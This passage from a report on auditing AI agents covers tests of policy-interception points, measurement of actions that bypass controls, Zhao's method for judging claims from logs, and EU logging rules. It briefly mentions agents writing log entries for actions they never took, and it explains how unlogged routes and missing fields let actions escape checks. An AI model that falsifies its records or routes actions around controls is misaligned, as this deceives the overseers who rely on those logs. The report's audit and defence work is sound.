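|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway before a tool server | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 878 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 857 |

In all 1,865 comparisons, the decision, the result of every rule and the other details Shaw compared were the same, and the log held one matching entry for each call. Two repetitions gave the same results.

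In five further requests, the hook failed to consult the decision point. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. In a fail-open session, it gave the coding agent no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records, so the coding agent's own permission settings determined whether the call ran. Shaw's generated cases found this defect after the hand-written ones had missed it. One interception place can therefore skip the check even when the policy is correct and the decision point applies it correctly.

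As tested, the hook couldn't carry 77% of the requests. Most of this gap came from the settings of the adapters, the test programs that fed requests to each place. Shaw identified those cases by reading the code. The real hook may therefore be able to apply many of these rules, but the tests didn't show that it does.

Missing information can weaken a control without causing an error. If a call reaches Oathpost's decision point without a destination, a rule that limits destinations counts as "not applicable" and doesn't block the call. A list of approved destinations would therefore give no protection behind a gateway that doesn't supply the destination, and the log would show this only in the individual rule results. The shop's 30-day rule could fail the same way at a network proxy if the request contains no delivery date. The shop therefore needs to test a forbidden call for each rule at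 each place, rather than one call per rule.

Shaw also deliberately introduced faults into the software. One was the loss of arguments described earlier, which in 97 of 217 cases showed up only in the recorded request. Another removed the destination from requests at the network proxy. Comparing decisions and rule results revealed this fault in 46 of 131 cases, while comparing the recorded requests revealed it in all of them. Such a fault does no harm until someone adds a rule that needs the missing information, so a tester should compare the recorded arguments with those in the test call even when the denial works.

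The tests detected all of these planted faults that could have had a visible effect, but Shaw had built the tests to catch these kinds of faults. They detected only 76 of 149 small changes to the interception code itself, although some of the other 73 may not have changed how the software behaved.

Shaw also made 350 changes to the code of Oathpost's two policy engines and the components they share. Of the 343 changes that gave a result, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one request, and 25% went unnoticed. Five changes to shared code made both engines give the same wrong answer, and were caught only by comparison with an expected answer that a person had written in advance. The shop should likewise write down the right result of each test call beforehand, not merely check that two parts of the system agree.

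As in the crash tests, Shaw built both the product and its tests and ran everything on one laptop. The requests were artificial, and no real coding agent took part. The agreement between the four places is therefore encouraging, but it covers only one product and was reported by that product's developer. The defect is more persuasive evidence, because a developer has little reason to invent a defect in their own product.

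### Measuring how much a control examines

Shaw assumed that every call passes through some interception place. Toyoda and colleagues measured how far that is true, using the operating system's kernel as an independent witness. Their system, guardscope, runs a fixed set of 15 actions through an agent's harness while a sensor records what the kernel observed. A program then compares the sensor's record with the control's decision records and puts each action in one of three main classes:

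- Checked: the action passed through the control, which allowed or denied it.
- Bypassed: the action took effect without passing through the control.
- Prevented: something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

The program counts a logged denial as confirmed only if the kernel's record contains no trace of the action. It also puts prevented actions in a separate class, which avoids attributing a block to the policy when something else caused it.

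Toyoda and colleagues tested eight arrangements, one of them with no control. They used real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. When they repeated one arrangement with a second harness, they got the same counts. They found that a control's position limits its coverage, however good its rules are, because it can examine only the actions that pass through that position.

Adding another control helps only if it is placed where it can check actions the existing controls miss. In one arrangement, the harness's own permission checks and a gateway together examined seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect without any policy check. A control in the kernel examined seven of those eight, so adding it should have raised the total to 14. But a kernel control works with details such as file paths and network addresses, not the name of the tool or the agent's session,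 so it would be a poor place to enforce a 30-day limit on refunds.

The researchers chose the 15 actions to represent different kinds of activity, not how often agents do each one, so these counts aren't typical coverage rates. The actions used only four of the 15 routes the researchers had identified between an agent and its effects, and the conclusions about the other 11 come from analysing the designs. "Checked" doesn't mean the control made the right decision, since a policy that allows everything could still check every action. The kernel's record doesn't contain the content of a request, so the program has to match events to actions by details such as the address contacted.

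Coverage and denial tests therefore measure different things, and the shop needs both. Suppose its control stops 99% of the forbidden refunds that reach it, but 10% of forbidden refunds bypass it. The control then stops about 89% of all forbidden refunds (0.90 × 0.99). Sending another 3,000 test calls through the refund tool would not reveal the 10% that bypass the control.

The shop should therefore try a forbidden refund through every route in its diagram, including a script that uses the stored payment key. If the script's refund goes through, the shop should replace the key, rerun the script with the old one, and check that the payment service itself refuses the request.

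## Deciding whether a claim about the agent is supported

The checks so far produce findings, such as a denied refund that the payment service paid anyway. A reviewer must then decide what those findings mean for a claim like "our agent follows our refund policy". Many claims are too vague for any finding to settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a method for making a claim precise enough to check and for choosing between three verdicts.

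### Making the claim precise

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The reviewer must be able to obtain the records and must know who writes each one. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "A person approves every external email" is better but still gives no policy version, period or record.

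Zhao rewrites the email claim for an imaginary firm whose agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The policy relies on grants, which are permissions that an authorization server issues. Here the grant names the email's recipient and the attachment's hash. The last column applies the same method to the shop.

| Element | The firm's emails | The shop's refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a grant for each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it | Refund policy, version 12: at most $300, within 30 days of delivery |
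| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 | Refunds that the agent issued in June |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries | The decision point's log, the payment service's list of refunds, and the courier's delivery dates |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts described below | The same |

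Both sides should agree on all this before anyone reads the records, for the same reason that the shop should write down its exemptions before a reconciliation.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and requires only one approval for a batch of documents. An operator could keep narrowing a claim until the agent was sure to pass, so a buyer should compare the final wording with the statement in the sales material.

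Zhao adapted the method from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, a practitioner asks before starting whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Another standard, ISA 315, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event). A "refund paid" entry for a refund that never ran fails the occurrence test, but an "allow" entry for the same refund passes because the decision to allow it did happen.

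### The three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the verdicts are as follows:

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
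- **Undecidable:** the records justify neither of the other verdicts. The reviewer then names the missing record.

Nian and colleagues' framework evaluated actions one at a time, so a verdict on one action did not require evidence that the log had captured all the others.

These definitions are strict. A single $301 refund among 945 contradicts the claim that every refund stayed within the limit. The verdict would be the same for 500 such refunds, so the reviewer should also report the number and size of the violations. Professional auditors disregard errors too small to matter and draw conclusions from samples, but Zhao leaves both practices out. Under these definitions, a clean sample of 50 refunds can't support a claim about all 945. An operator that wants credit for a low failure rate should instead make a claim such as "at least 99% of refunds met the policy" and agree on a rule for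 judging it from a sample.

### Four emails

Zhao invented the firm's records for teaching and did not run an agent. The identity team runs the authorization server, and the IT department runs the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The gateway hashes each attachment it delivers.

The agent's settings alone can't establish whether the claim about March is true, because they only show what the agent could do, not what it did. They let it email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer, and they include an approval step.

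The three records of the first email, tx-19, agree. The authorization server logged that a user had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. Three seconds later the agent logged the email under that grant, and a second after that the gateway logged the delivery of an attachment with the same hash. This email met the policy, but the March claim still depends on all the other emails.

The agent sent email tx-23 to a press address after a user confirmed it on screen. The agent's log contains the confirmation but no grant. The gateway shows that the email was delivered. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant that covers the delivery, so this one email contradicts the whole March claim.

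For tx-23, the reviewer should report that the email lacked the required grant, not that the agent sent it without a person's approval. The user may have read the email and wanted to send it, in which case the firm's original statement was true of that email.

For tx-31, the agent's log again lists no grant, but a storage migration destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable, and Zhao says reporting a violation would be an error. The reviewer should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

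A verdict of "undecidable" when records are missing is fair to an operator who lost a log by accident, but it also lets a careless or dishonest operator avoid a "contradicted" verdict that a better log might have produced. Zhao asks whether missing records should ever count as a violation but doesn't answer. A buyer can settle this in the contract, for example by treating any payment without a surviving approval record as unapproved.

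The last email appears only in the gateway's records, which list four emails with attachments from the agent's account. The agent's log lists three, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the last email by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no matching grant, but the claim about this email is still undecidable because nobody has shown that the agent sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the reviewer could probably tell whether the agent sent the email.

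### Why an approval must name the arguments

The confirmation for tx-23 contains only a user's account and a time. The agent's log lists it next to the recipient and the attachment's hash, but nothing establishes that the user saw either of them. In addition, the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation.

Suppose a manager at the shop approves a $240 refund on order 7731, and faulty software then changes the amount to $420. If the approval record contains only "refund approved, 10:02", it fits both refunds. If it also includes the order number and amount, it fits only the $240 refund, and a payment service that checks it can refuse to pay $420. The same check protected tx-19, because a different attachment would have had a different hash at the gateway.

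A draft internet standard treats confirmations the same way. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposed using existing login and permission standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. By September, it had become an IETF working-group draft under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Under AIMS, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and software must tie them to a grant from the authorization server.

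P-7 allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient. Some people would rather have a person approve every action separately. Zhao replies that constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking, and that a grant for a defined batch can still be checked. Zhao is right about checking, but people can approve a long batch carelessly too. Zhao gives no data comparing the two approaches, and neither kind of record shows what the approver understood.

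### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao proves three limits on what records can support, using a simple model with these assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It may leave actions out of its records, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records.
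- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Two different histories of the same month could leave the same log, containing only emails a and b. In one, the agent sent only those two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". By Zhao's more general lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" whenever the same records fit one history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false.

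The first of three corollaries, about coverage, is that no sound rule can ever support the claim if an extra violation could always have happened without changing any of the independent records that the reviewer reads. If the claim is true for a given month, the agent could have sent one more email that month that broke the policy, and not logged it. The records would be identical but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies.

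The corollary on authorization covers policies that require a person to approve each action together with its arguments. If the independent records don't show such an approval for an action, they are also consistent with nobody having approved it. The agent's own log doesn't settle the question, because under the proof's assumptions an approval recorded there could be false. The same is true if an independent record shows the approval but omits an argument such as the amount.

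The corollary on completeness shows why a signed, tamper-evident log is not enough. If the agent sent an email without logging it, the signatures, the hash chain and any outsider's checkpoint of the entries would all still verify. The hash chain did verify in the falsified aider runs.

### Why one exception is enough

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The email went out without a grant covering it in every history that fits the records for tx-23, so the claim about March is false whatever happened to the other emails.

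Some violations are even easier to establish. If the payment service lists a $420 refund, the amount alone breaks the $300 limit, and the reviewer only has to show that the agent issued it. A missing approval is harder to establish, because the reviewer must also show that the log of approvals is complete. Zhao stipulates that it is complete for tx-23. In practice, showing this would take evidence like Oathpost's crash tests. If the authorization server could have lost an entry that day, tx-23 would be as undecidable as tx-31.

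To support the claim, the reviewer needs records that would have revealed a violation anywhere in scope. Meeting the corollaries' conditions is necessary but not sufficient. Matching every email delivery at the gateway to a grant is enough only if no email can bypass the gateway, and someone has to test that separately.

Zhao applies the same approach to other common claims, including these four:

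| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of each control, matched with those in force | Whether the documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | A two-way comparison with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
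| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy's text and version, applied to records of the actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | A check against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is really tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |

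### If the assumptions are wrong

An independent writer can make mistakes. If the gateway failed to log an email, a reviewer might wrongly support the claim. If the gateway attributed an employee's email to the agent, or the authorization server lost a grant without anyone noticing, the reviewer might wrongly contradict the claim. A wrong contradiction can ruin people, as it did the postmasters whom courts convicted on Horizon's figures.

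The three corollaries still hold after this change. Allowing for mistakes adds possible histories and removes none, so records that were inconclusive before are still inconclusive. But the proof that one exception is enough no longer works, because it assumes the writers are accurate. If any writer might be wrong about anything, every claim is undecidable. A reviewer therefore has to judge how likely a mistake is, and should look for a third record before accusing anyone. For a disputed refund, that could be the customer's bank statement.

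Agents can also record actions they never took, as in the Gemini CLI case. Invented entries can make a false claim look true, such as a claim that the agent revoked a former employee's access. They can also raise a compliance rate by adding harmless actions to the log. A reviewer can prevent both problems by counting an action only if an independent record shows it.

The verdict on tx-23 also depends on this assumption. The gateway shows that the email went out, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry could be false, a person might have sent the email from the shared account. The sender would then be unknown, as with the fourth email, and the verdict would change from "contradicted" to "undecidable" unless the gateway had recorded which program connected.

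Whether a record is independent also depends on whom the reader doubts. Zhao treats the identity team and the IT department as outside the audited party's control, which is reasonable when checking whether the agent's own team is honest. A customer who doubts the whole firm has no independent record in this case, because the same management controls all three teams. An agent that can operate a user's signed-in browser could also approve its own grants, and the server would record those grants as the user's.

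Nobody has yet measured how well reviewers do with this method. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often reviewers reach the correct verdict, which may be "undecidable".

### What the EU AI Act requires

Logs can comply with the law without making a claim checkable, and a verdict about a stated policy doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a system after its sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Zhao argues that this isn't sufficient because the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. The article lists minimum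 contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

Two other articles cover how long organisations must keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, which develop high-risk systems or have them developed. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains a matching rule for deployers, which use the systems. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An operator may therefore have lawfully deleted the logs by the time a reviewer starts in October to check a claim about March. Both duties concern logs that the AI system itself generates, so they probably don't cover a payment service's list or a mail gateway's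 log. A buyer who may need those records should agree on a retention period by contract.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late, but left the wording of the three rules unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on subjects including Articles 12 and 26, and these could give more detail on the contents of a log. The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system,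 so its customers would have to rely on contracts.

### Standards and guidance still in progress

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail of Article 12: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. According to Zhao, ISO's records show that the final vote on ISO/IEC 24970 (stage 50.20) began on 28 August. Such votes normally last eight weeks, so this one should have ended in late October, and readers can check whether ISO has since published the standard. At the end of September, prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval.

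VDE, a German electrical engineering association, explains that the European draft uses risk management to identify which events a system should log. Two companies could therefore follow it and log different things. A vendor that says its logs conform to either standard should state the version and supply the list of events.

AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and sets seven minimum fields. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient or a refund's amount. A log could therefore meet the AIMS minimum and still be useless for checking the shop's $300 limit. AIMS also leaves each deployment to set its own policy and decide how to test compliance. As an IETF draft, it creates no legal duty.

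Under Sharif's draft, the log instead stores a hash of each tool call's parameters. An auditor who gets the parameters from somewhere else can confirm that they match, but can't read the amount from the hash. Once an outside authority has certified the agent's identity, the draft recommends, but doesn't require, that a component independent of the agent write the records. The draft also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act applies in full, although it came out after the postponement, and a product brochure based on it could easily repeat that mistake.

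The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in the summer of 2026. AI 300-1, on public documentation, covers datasets and models but leaves complete systems for later, so it has no field for an approval step or an execution policy. AI 200-2, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. Zhao gives an example from a benchmark for spotting agents with more access than they need. A set of detection rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, only slightly above the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent.

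The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, offers the broadest guidance. Its companion report on agents defines auditability as authorised parties' ability to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The report advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans, and advises deployers to protect the logs against tampering. With parameters and outcomes in the log, the shop could check whether refunds stayed within its limit.

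The companion report's section on auditability doesn't require an independent writer for the record, so a log that fully followed it could still fail Zhao's coverage condition. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues say continuous monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. Applying that advice to audit logs would close most of the gap.

Public documents about agents describe activity records more often than independent checks. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents and found that 37 clearly described records of the agent's activity. Only four clearly described an independent check of the results, and one described a way for people to challenge an action. The sample favoured detailed documents and can't show controls that companies keep private, so a buyer who finds no mention of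 an independent record should ask the vendor whether one exists.
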